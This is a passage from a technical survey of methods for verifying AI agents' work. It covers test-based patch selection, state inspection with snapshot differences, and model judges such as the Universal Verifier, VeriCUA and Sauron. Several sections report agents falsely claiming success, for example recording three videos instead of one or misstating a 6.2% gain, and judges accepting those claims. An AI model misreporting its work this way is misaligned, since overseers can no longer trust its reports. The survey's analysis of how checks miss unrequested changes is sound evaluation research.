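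Used alone, the tests and the scorer levelled off at similar points, 43.7% and 42.8%, but for different reasons. The tests produced too many ties, because on most tasks fewer than 20% of tests separated the best-ranked correct patches from the wrong ones. Many tests did not reproduce the fault, or failed on a correct patch, mainly because they had bugs. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

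The scorer produced few ties, but it relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. When it was given only the patch, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed run, the passages that most influenced its "yes" included the agent's claim that the fix worked. The drop alone doesn't prove a bias, since a trace also contains useful evidence, such as the output of commands the agent ran.

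Jain and colleagues combine them by keeping only the patches that the scorer ranks highest and adding each patch's score to its number of passed tests. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, it can only break ties among these patches. A patch with seven passes and a score of 0.4 beats one with six passes and a score of 0.9. This combination solved 51.0% of tasks and achieved over half of the possible gain from choosing well, compared with less than a third for either model alone.

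More than half of the improvement over the scorer alone came from existing regression tests, which raised the result to 47.4% without any generated tests. Extra testing was also a better use of compute than extra patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches per task raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually took less compute.

The scores are out of date, since the best systems had reached 80.9% on this benchmark by February 2026. Later work has challenged the conclusion that selection needs execution.

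### Scoring patches without running them

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to score patches without running tests. Pass/fail results can't rank two patches that both pass, and good tests are scarce because repository tests are often too specific and model-written tests are unreliable. Its scorer works like R2E-Gym's, but it was trained on more varied data and can read much longer traces.

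With 32 candidates per task, this scorer raised one coding model from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and a stronger one from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best selector based on generated tests, an extension of R2E-Gym's testing agent, reached 54.6% and 67.6%, respectively.

The scorer doesn't need to run tests, but it has to process long traces. It could score only 12.5% of the runs with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 88.3% with a limit of 64,000. Most traces were therefore between these two lengths, so scoring 32 runs of a task usually takes more than a million tokens.

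This method also relies on running tests, which Shum and colleagues used to label their training examples. When they trained a coding agent with rewards from both the scorer and the tests, it solved 54.8% of tasks, against 51.8% with rewards from tests alone. An agent trained with the scorer alone improved faster at first but then fell behind the one trained with both.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is meant to give patches a score people can interpret, without setting up an environment for each candidate. An agent explores the repository once and writes a checklist for the task. The items cover whether the patch changes only what it must, meets the stated requirements, leaves existing tests intact and should behave correctly when it runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model marks each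 item as met or not, and the patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets.

With 16 candidate patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the checklist selected a correct patch on 54.2% of tasks, compared with 50.2% for a model that judged the patch directly, 49.0% for generated tests, and 39.6% for random choice.

Checklists can also be too strict. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed items as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It classified the other 46% as noise, including items that required one particular fix. GPT-5 had also marked the items, so the split is only a rough guide.

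SWE-World replaces the test runner with a model that predicts the test report. Using these predictions to choose among eight attempts raised a coding agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2%. However, Sun and colleagues say the model's input includes the task's tests and a reference fix, and a new task has no reference fix.

SWE-RM and the checklists are good evidence that a capable reader's judgment can be a better way to choose between patches than model-written tests. They don't show this for good human-written tests, because both studies used hidden tests to determine which patches were correct.

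### Testing the tests that models write

Yin and colleagues measured how well models write checks for agent tasks, including tool calls and changes to an environment as well as code. For each of 222 tasks, a model received the instructions and the environment and wrote a program to accept or reject any proposed solution. Yin and colleagues then ran these programs on a total of 4,993 hidden cases. The valid cases included solutions that solved the task differently from the reference solution, and the invalid ones included near misses and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

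The reference checks are those that passed the audit in which Yin and colleagues dropped 45 tasks. Each check had to give the expected verdict on every case and repeat it when run again. The records had to link each verdict to the exact case and version of the check, and identical inputs could not have opposite labels. The cases had to rule out three useless checks: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. The researchers also deliberately broke the reference checks in 1,410 ways, for instance by removing a condition, and confirmed that the verdict changed on at least one case each time.

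The table shows 8 of the 19 models. The last column is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A check that gives every solution the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
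| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. Much of this apparent strictness came from checks that rejected every case of their task, valid or invalid. Among nine models with detailed records, such checks caused 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections. These checks get full credit for rejecting invalid solutions, although they cannot tell them from valid ones.

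In one banking task, the generated check rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless query missing from its list of permitted tools. The model had tried the check on its own solution, which didn't use that query, and it ran out of test executions before seeing the check accept anything. Yin and colleagues closely inspected 16 faulty checks. In eight, the model had tried only solutions that its mistaken condition allowed, and in the other eight it had submitted the check without ever seeing a valid solution pass.

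A team should therefore run each generated check on at least one known good result before relying on it. In a separate batch of 222 checks written by GPT-6-astra, between 68 and 75 rejected everything, and these caused over 93% of the false rejections. Running each check on a single valid solution would have exposed them all. The team would then have to repair those checks or record "no verdict" for about a third of the tasks, which is better than discarding good work. Running each check on a known bad result, such as the unrepaired code, exposes those that accept everything.

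Failing on the faulty code and passing on the reference fix is only a minimum requirement for a test. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 82,579 patches for 619 coding tasks. Tests by GPT-5.6-sol met the requirement in 59.3% of tasks. Across all tasks, they rejected 88.6% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones. Lu and colleagues had removed the easiest tasks, so these rates are probably worse than on an ordinary mix.

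In one example, the generated test passed on the reference fix but also required an error message for an empty setting. The request had not asked for one, and a correct patch without the message failed the test. A second known-good result should therefore differ from the first in some way the task permits.

The shop can take known good results from old refunds that a reviewer has approved. If nobody has fixed a fault yet, the shop has no correct patch to try, but it can still run the new test on the old code and check why the test fails. If the test fails because the refund rule returns the wrong answer, it has probably reproduced the fault. A test that crashes because of its own bug would also reject a correct patch.

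## State inspection: reading what the agent changed

When an agent issues a refund, a check can directly read the resulting changes in the shop's systems. There is no program to run, as there would be if the agent had edited the refund code.

### From a starting state to a verdict

Suppose a customer has returned everything in order 1041, and the agent must refund the $60, add the refund to the tracking sheet and email the customer. The shop wants to try out a new model on this task in a copy of its systems. The check then has four steps:

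1. Fix the starting state, so that every run begins with the same data. Here, order 1041 has a payment of $60 and no refund.
2. Let the agent act until it stops, then save any open files. An edit to the sheet that exists only in memory would not show up in the file.
3. Read the relevant rows, files or settings.
4. Evaluate a condition on them, or compare them with a target state.

The condition could look like this:

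```
pass if
  refund table has exactly 1 row for order 1041, amount 60
  tracking sheet has exactly 1 row for order 1041, amount 60
  outbox has exactly 1 new message to the customer
```

The agent's report has no influence on this verdict. However, a run that also refunded order 1042 would pass, because no line of the condition reads that order. To catch it, the shop can copy its data before the run and list every difference afterwards:

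| Difference after the run | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Refund table: new row, order 1041, $60 | Expected |
| Order 1041: refunded amount changed from $0 to $60 | Expected |
| Order 1041: time of last change | Ignored |
| Tracking sheet: new row, order 1041, $60 | Expected |
| Outbox: new message to the customer | Expected |
| Refund table: new row, order 1042, $35 | Unexpected, so the run fails |

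*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses two terms from program specification for these requirements. The *postcondition* is that the requested changes are present, and the *frame condition* is that nothing else changed.

### Targeted queries, target states and snapshot differences

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) relies on targeted queries. Each of its 369 tasks runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can reset to a saved snapshot. Setup then follows a configuration file to download the task's files and open the right programs, which avoids storing a separate snapshot of gigabytes for every task. After the run, a script fetches whatever the task's check needs. For example, one check reads the browser's stored cookies to see whether the agent deleted Amazon's. If the right answer changes over time, such as a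 paper's citation count, the check looks up the current value.

Such queries run quickly but take a long time to write. The tasks needed 134 evaluation functions, and some required reverse engineering, for example to decrypt account data in an email program. *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark that spans several platforms, also reads documents, application databases and external storage. It includes task variants with known solutions, which are used to debug the checks.

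τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, compares the whole database with a target state instead. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, annotate each task with the correct write actions, which determine the target. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but prefers the option that saves more money if only one is possible. The run passes only if the return of the bottle is the sole change to the database and the agent's messages contain two amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can word its messages freely and look up as much as it likes.

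This comparison covers the frame condition without a list of what must stay the same, but it needs tasks with exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore specified details such as the payment method more precisely than real customers usually do, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities.

A *snapshot difference* allows more variation. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on 224 tasks in replicas of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar. It copies every table before and after the run, matches rows by their keys, and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified rows. Each task lists the expected changes, specifying the table, conditions on the fields and the number of rows. A condition can require only that a message contain a certain phrase, so different wordings can pass. The task also lists fields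 to ignore, such as timestamps. Any change that is neither expected nor ignored gives the run a score of zero, however much of the task the agent completed.

Pysklo and colleagues present the snapshot difference as an advance on τ-bench, which they say does not check for unrelated changes. That seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' requirement that the final database be identical to the target. A clearer advantage of the snapshot difference is that it can accept several outcomes.

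A targeted query reads a few rows and works on a live system, while a snapshot difference needs two copies of everything in scope and an environment nobody else is using. In the shop's live database, the differences would also include every refund a clerk issued during the run. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this by giving each run its own copy of the database.

### Changes nobody asked for

Many published checks test well whether the agent made the required change (the postcondition) but test badly whether it left everything else unchanged (the frame condition). Abrich, whose company makes software for automating screen tasks, examined two benchmarks by making small edits to correct runs and grading the results.

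The first, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps and checks which database records the agent changed. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The tests check that the agent didn't change old requests and that each new request went to a coworker who owes money. But they don't count the new requests, so a run passes even if the agent asks the same coworker twice.

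Abrich took correct runs of 48 tasks, three from each of 16 templates, and repeated the last write in each run. In most templates, the repeat had no recorded effect or the tests caught it. In two templates, the repeat created a duplicate record in all six runs, and the tests still passed them. Adding one line to each template's tests to count the new records made them reject all six, and the correct runs still passed.

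WorkArena, the second benchmark, has agents fill in forms in business software. Its check reads the requested fields and relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to other fields. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the script's record of changes before the check can read it. The check passed all 36 runs in which Abrich filled in one extra field. Running it after every entry caught many of these errors, but missed them when the extra entry came last and went into a text field or a field that links to another record. In a further test, a repaired version that kept the record of changes outside the page caught all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

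The same checks made no confirmed errors on runs with missing work or wrong values. They rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and the other nine were harmless because the form's default value was already right. Abrich wrote all the edits after reading the checks' code, so these counts show which errors the checks miss but not how often agents make them. Agents do make duplicate requests unprompted, though. In AppWorld's published runs, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request repeated the call, and 6 of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed the benchmark's tests.

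Unrequested changes can also come from software that the agent never called. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The update sets off a database trigger, an automatic rule that adds a notification. Rereading the invoice confirms the payment status but misses the notification.

The EffectMatch system requires the application to state the permitted changes in advance. It runs the update in a transaction, a group of writes that the database can still undo, and reads a log of every write in it. If the log matches the permitted changes, EffectMatch makes the transaction permanent. If it doesn't, EffectMatch undoes all the writes. It returns a third verdict, *indeterminate*, when it cannot establish that it observed all the changes. On twelve business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct run through and stopped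 all 39 combinations of task and planted fault.

The shop could use this method to inspect its own tables before a refund becomes final. However, its database cannot undo a payment request to an outside bank. The list of permitted changes also has to come from the shop. If the agent wrote the list after picking the wrong order, it would approve a refund on that order.

### State checks compared with a judge that reads screenshots

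*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares state checks directly with a semantic judge. OpenComputer is a set of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. For each program, a coding agent wrote functions that read the program's state from the most reliable source available, such as a saved file, a settings database or a scripting interface.

Wei and colleagues compared state checks with a judge on 120 completed runs that people had also labelled. Both methods used the same checklists. The state checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs (94%), and the judge matched it on 95 (79%). The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, 97.3% against 92.2%, because one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole run. The study reports only agreement, so the split between false accepts and false rejects is unknown.

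The judge read the agent's actions and reasoning, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and could ask for more screenshots. Even so, some decisive facts were nearly invisible to it. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed "alpha beta" into one. This looks almost the same as the correct result on screen, but the difference is clear in the file. In command-line tasks, an error message could scroll out of view, or the last screenshot could give no sign that an output file was missing.

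Two features of the comparison favour the state checks. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that these checks could not fully verify, such as drawing an arrow that visibly connects two boxes. They had also debugged the checks extensively. Agreement with the human verdicts was 85.2% before debugging, so more than half of the checks' final lead over the judge came from that debugging.

The debugging used 450 simple tasks. An agent attempted each one, and a model compared its own assessment of the result with the check's verdict. The model and the check disagreed on 159 tasks, and the check was at fault in 76 of these. About one check in six was therefore faulty, even though the underlying functions had already passed their own tests. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76 faulty checks within three attempts.

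One of the faulty checks concerned darktable, a photo program in which the agent had correctly tagged three images. The check looked for the tags in `library.db`, but darktable stores their definitions in `data.db`. The query failed with a missing table error, and the check counted the error as a missing tag, which made four of its ten items wrong. A check should return "no verdict" when its query fails, because a failed query provides no evidence about the agent's work.

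### VeriCUA: checks written for each task

Writing and debugging checks for 33 programs is a lot of work. VeriCUA, the verifier from Sun and colleagues, instead has a model decide what to inspect for each task. It distinguishes three sources of evidence:

- The *trace* contains the recorded screens, actions and reasoning.
- The *surface* is what the interface displays now, in a new screenshot or a list of its elements.
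- The *persisted state* consists of files, application databases and stored settings.

If the task was to save a note, the trace can show that the agent typed the text, the surface can show that the text is on the screen, and the persisted state can show that the app saved it.

VeriCUA first identifies which apps, folders and databases exist, then turns the instruction into a list of requirements. Where possible, it writes two checks for each essential requirement that test for the same fact in different ways. Each check is a series of read-only commands and a condition their output must meet. The software that runs the commands labels every result with its source, so the model cannot present a guess as something read from a database.

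In VeriCUA, an agent's claim such as "I have saved the note" can suggest where to look but never counts as proof. Confirming a requirement takes one read of persisted state, while refuting one takes two separate reads. A run passes if every essential requirement is confirmed and fails if any is refuted. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

In one phone task, the agent was supposed to record one video but recorded three and reported success. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store, while both simpler checks in the comparison passed the run. Across the three test environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of such false reports of success.

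One of the simpler checks is a vision-language model that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. The other is a program that reads the state, which a model writes for each task without first exploring the device. All three checks use Gemini 3 Flash. ScienceBoard, the third environment, consists of tasks in scientific software. In the table, VeriCUA's abstentions count as fails except in the last column.

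| Environment | Check | False accepts | False rejects | Accuracy | Cases decided | Accuracy on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 15.4% | 30.3% | 78.4% | 100% | 78.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated program | 16.9% | 15.2% | 82.4% | 100% | 82.4% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 27.9% | 25.0% | 73.4% | 100% | 73.4% |
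| OSWorld | Generated program | 25.9% | 21.9% | 75.9% | 100% | 75.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 24.8% | 40.0% | 71.6% | 100% | 71.6% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated program | 21.7% | 27.5% | 76.9% | 100% | 76.9% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA cut false accepts by more than half compared with the generated program, but it used 39,200 tokens (2.4 times as many) and took 97 seconds (1.6 times as long) per run. Sun and colleagues don't report token use or running time for the screenshot judge, but it needs only one short call.

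The false-accept rate is lower in all three environments, though the AndroidWorld figures rest on few runs. A more detailed breakdown shows VeriCUA accepting 3 of 41 wrong runs, which is 7.3% rather than 7.7%. On OSWorld, many of its apparent false accepts were mistakes by the official evaluator. The accuracy figures for ScienceBoard look better than they are. The agent failed 76% of the tasks there, so a check that rejected every run would be about 76% accurate, almost the same as the generated program.

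VeriCUA wrongly rejects good runs more often than the generated program does on OSWorld and ScienceBoard. A team that wants to keep as many good runs as possible might prefer the program there, which also uses fewer resources, while a team selecting training examples would probably accept losing some good runs.

### Abstaining when the evidence is missing

Part of VeriCUA's false reject rate comes from counting abstentions as failures. If a shop checks 1,000 refunds a day, a verifier that decides 82% of them leaves 180 undecided. Rejecting all 180 would block many good refunds, and accepting them all would let any bad ones through, so they need another check or a person to review them.

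A verifier can raise its accuracy on decided cases by skipping hard ones, so that measure is a poor basis for comparing checks. Accuracy over all runs, with abstentions counted as fails, is fairer.

A verifier abstains less often when it can read stored state as well as the interface. When VeriCUA could inspect only the interface on AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of the runs and had a false reject rate of 42.4%. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82%, and the false reject rate fell to 12.1%. It accepted 3 wrong runs in each case. Every additional correct decision from the code-based checks depended on reading a file or an app's stored data.

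Repeating the inspection also helps, but it uses more tokens. Sun and colleagues combined several passes over a set of mostly difficult AndroidWorld runs, keeping a verdict unless two passes contradicted each other. With three standard passes and one that could also look at images, they reached a verdict on 87% of the runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. Each pass used 43,000 to 51,000 tokens, so all four used nearly 200,000 tokens per run.

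A team can also change how much evidence a verdict requires. Requiring more refutations before failing a case makes fail verdicts more reliable but leaves more cases undecided. VeriCUA stores its findings and applies fixed rules to them, so a team can try different thresholds on old cases without repeating the inspections.

### Where state inspection goes wrong

The final state rarely records the steps that led to it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a τ-bench task even if it returns an item without the customer's confirmation, which violates the policy. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that a single check of the final state ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation. Checking a rule about the order of actions or the customer's consent requires reading the trace.

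Even a check that reads the result may read only part of it. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the user asks for the shortest walking route, and a check that reads only the stops along the way would accept a driving route. The benchmark's tasks take people a median of 1.6 hours. It uses an average of 27 checks per task and gives partial credit. Most of the checks read files or application state, but model judges contribute 11.5% of the total score, for questions such as whether an email suits its context.

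State inspection requires read access to the systems the agent changed, which can be hard to get. A shop can query its own order table, but it may have no way to read the bank's records or the customer's inbox. Pysklo and colleagues had to build replicas of the services they tested.

A check can also reject a valid result that its author did not foresee. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 runs that OSWorld's checks had marked as failed and found 8 in which the agent had completed the task in another valid way. It found no such case among 24 failed runs from WorkArena, where the check reads specific fields in specific records. These figures are shares of failed runs, so they don't measure how often the checks reject valid results.

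In the worst case, no run can reach the target. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 websites with tasks for agents. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible at first, and 94.8% were after automatic repairs. Trying to produce one known good result exposes the problem, as it does with generated tests.

The opposite error occurs when a check compares the agent's outputs only with one another. If the agent refunds $50 instead of $60, enters $50 in the tracking sheet and writes "$50" in the email, the check passes because all three amounts agree. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several programs, has this weakness in 76 of its 135 final checks, which refer only to values computed during the run. At least one value in a check should come from a source the agent did not write, such as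 the original payment record.

On a live system, the data can also be out of date. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that copies of a database lag behind the original, and that a request can time out after its write has succeeded. If the shop's check queries a lagging copy right after a refund, it will miss the refund and fail a correct run. If the agent then issues the refund again, the customer gets the money twice. The check should read the original database, or wait and read again before it reports that a refund is missing.

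## Semantic judges: models that read the record or look for evidence

The shop needs a semantic judge for requirements that no rule, test or query can settle, such as whether a refund email is polite. The judge's accuracy depends largely on what it reads, because the agent's own account of its work, which is the easiest evidence to supply, is sometimes false.

### Judging in one call

The simplest semantic judge makes a single model call:

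1. A program collects the task, meaning what the customer and the shop asked for.
2. It adds one or more criteria that the work must meet.
3. It selects the parts of the trace that bear on those criteria.
4. The model reads all this and returns a verdict, usually with a short reason.

For the refund email, the input and output might look like this:

```
Task:       Refund order 1041 and email the customer.
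Criterion:  The email states the amount that the shop refunded.
Evidence:   payment tool result: order 1041, refunded 60.00
            email: "We have refunded $50 to your card."
Verdict:    not met (the email says $50, the tool refunded $60)
```

The verdict depends on the third step. Without the payment result, the model would have no reason to doubt the $50.

*AgentRewardBench* tested 12 judges in 2025, most of them of this kind. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, covering 351 web tasks. Six experts labelled whether each run succeeded, whether it risked side effects and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself. The researchers' own judge assesses all three in one call. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions from every step, but only the final web page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's elements).

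No judge reached 70% precision. The best, which used GPT-4o and the accessibility tree, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall, so about 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. If a quarter of all runs had succeeded, it would have accepted about 12% of the failed ones. The benchmarks' own rules had higher precision, 83.8%, but accepted far fewer of the successful runs.

The errors affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, experts judged that the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 42.3% of its runs and the Qwen2.5-VL agent in 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge's success rates for them were 50.0% and 52.6%, which reversed their order.

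This kind of judge is also bad at detecting unrequested changes. When a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, flagged a run for side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time. Comparing snapshots is much better suited to finding such changes.

### When the judge believes the agent

Many of the GPT-4o judge's mistakes came from accepting what the agent wrote. In one task, a user wanted a search filter that included a particular ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated this claim in its reasoning, although no filter was active. In another, the agent opened the second item in the first row of a page but described it as the item in the second row. The judge had no screenshot to compare with this description and accepted it.

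A judge that sees only the final message has even less to compare. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested one on runs of a personal assistant agent. The judge accepted 17% of the criteria the agent had not met. It also rejected about 31% of those the agent had met, probably because the message often contained no evidence either way. In one example, the agent worked through 51 recorded events and then replied only that it had updated the report. A strict judge will reject most claims about such a run, and a lenient one will accept them without evidence.

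### Long traces

The obvious remedy is to give the judge the whole trace, but the trace may exceed the judge's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, found that many raw traces were too long. They made them fit by removing repeated messages, since each model call in a trace tends to include the whole conversation up to that point.

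Long inputs also use many tokens, especially when the judge makes several calls. If a trace has 40,000 tokens and the judge makes a separate call with the full trace for each of 26 criteria, judging one run takes over a million input tokens. A judge that works in several turns has the same problem, because each turn sends the trace again.

It is less clear whether extra input makes the verdict worse. In *AgentRewardBench*, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot alone and 62.1% with the screenshot and the accessibility tree. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted it. Sanayei and colleagues found no such effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. When they gave their judge the full trace instead of letting it search, accuracy rose very slightly and the cost tripled. A typical run in their main collection has only 53 events, so the result may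 not hold for traces with hundreds of steps. For runs of ordinary length, though, cost is now a better reason than accuracy to limit what the judge reads.

### Splitting the task into criteria

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that the judge scores separately. For the refund, it might require that the agent looked up the order first, that the refund was $60, that the email states this amount and that the email is polite. The shop can then see which criteria failed, and can check the first criterion with a rule and the second with a database query instead of the judge.

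Models can write rubrics, but they make characteristic mistakes. While building a judge for web tasks, Rosset and colleagues found four that they could fix:

- **Invented requirements.** A user asked for a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify. The rubric also demanded ticket information and links, so agents that had done the task lost points.
- **One mistake counted twice.** An agent had to find the band member with the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The repaired rubric deducts points for the name but not for the net worth, which was correct for the man the agent had chosen.
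- **Criteria fitted to the run.** When the same call wrote and scored the rubric, the model wrote criteria that the agent had already met. The judge now writes the rubric before it sees the run.
- **Criteria that don't apply.** If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, only one of the two criteria should count. The judge decides which after seeing what was in stock.

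Rosset and colleagues estimate that about half of their judge's improvement in agreement with human labels came from better rubrics, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

Splitting a judgment into parts doesn't guarantee that each part adds much information. Podivilov and colleagues have a judge write separate reviews of a coding agent's result, obedience to instructions, tool use, avoidable mistakes and pleasantness. Across 15 systems, the correlations between these five scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. Better agents may really be better on all five, but a team that only wants to rank agents could probably manage with fewer reviews.

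### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft published a judge called the Universal Verifier in April 2026. The first of its four design principles is good rubrics.

The second is to score process and outcome separately. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned on the criteria that apply. The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but a login page prevents the purchase, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. On a set of web tasks called WebTailBench, the Universal Verifier rated 63.5% of a GPT-5 agent's runs as successful on process but 39.9% on outcome.

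The third principle is to separate failures the agent could have avoided from those it couldn't. A sold-out product doesn't lower the process score, but choosing the wrong product or giving up after one attempt does.

The fourth concerns screenshots. A judge that looks only at the last few can miss decisive evidence, and one that receives all of them has to find a few relevant images among dozens. The Universal Verifier therefore rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, using one model call per screenshot. It then examines in detail only the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, preferring later ones in a tie. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and 3 criteria, it kept 10 screenshots and made 65 model calls in total. Most of these calls can run in parallel, and a small model can do the initial rating.

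The judge also scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions alone and then with the screenshots, to catch unsupported claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a quality score by 6.2%, but the page on its screen showed 2.8%. A separate step checks for actions the user didn't request, such as adding a product to the cart when asked only to compare delivery times.

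Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges, the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge, on two sets of runs by the same small agent. Their own experts labelled the 140 runs in the first set, and outside annotators labelled the 106 in the second. The table gives the error rates on outcome, with results for the first set before the slash. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels beyond that expected by chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

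| Judge | Model | False accepts | False rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

The 8% is a better guide to new runs than the 1%, because the expert who designed the judge had tested each version of it on the first set.

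The newer model explains part of the improvement, though Rosset and colleagues credit the design instead. On the first set, switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 without changing its design cut its false accepts from 45% to 10%, most of the way to the new design's 1%. But the switch also made both older judges reject many more good runs, so their overall agreement with people rose much less, and WebJudge's fell on the first set. The new design avoids most of this trade-off, although it still rejects nearly a third of the good runs.

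The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs in the second set succeeded. Because there were so few successes, about 4 in 10 of the runs that the Universal Verifier accepted in that set were failures, even though its false accept rate was low.

The judge's agreement with people is also close to the highest that can be measured with these labels, because the outside annotators on the second set agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57. Across runs with identical prompts, the judge's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71.

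### Sauron: a judge that has to prove its claims

The Universal Verifier works from the recorded run. An evidence-gathering judge can also inspect the state the agent left behind, choosing where to look as it goes. Sanayei and colleagues built one called Sauron, which must support each verdict with claims confirmed in a separate step.

In their example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. Three of the 30 criteria are:

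- The stored goal of the house fund is $20,000.
- The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data that the agent retrieved.
- The agent consulted the Chase account before it reported the total.

The first needs only the state, the second needs both state and trace, and the third needs only the trace. Sauron works in four steps:

1. **Group the criteria.** A small model groups criteria that need the same evidence. The last two belong together because both depend on the Chase account data. Each group gets its own investigator, a model with search tools, and the investigators work in parallel.
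2. **Search.** The investigator never receives the whole trace or state. It makes a broad search to find relevant entries and then reads specific values. Each result has a size limit, 24,000 characters by default. Here, the investigator finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
3. **Check each claim.** The investigator submits each finding with a pointer to its source, and Sauron fetches that source again. Code compares exact values, such as the $20,000. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited passage and decides whether the passage fully supports it.
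4. **Accept or return the verdict.** The investigator proposes a verdict and cites its confirmed claims. Sauron accepts it only if they support it. The two Amazon totals differ, so the second criterion is not met.

If an investigator runs out of budget, Sauron marks the remaining criteria as not met and records that the evidence was missing. VeriCUA would abstain in the same situation.

Sanayei and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and tested it on 860 criteria, which included many planted faults. They measured accuracy by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with unmet criteria as the positive class. The full system scored 0.96. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Investigating every criterion separately increased the cost by 63% and gave no benefit. Accepting claims without checking them lowered F1 by 0.03 and the cost by 40%, so a team with a tight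 budget might reasonably skip the check.

### What access to evidence costs

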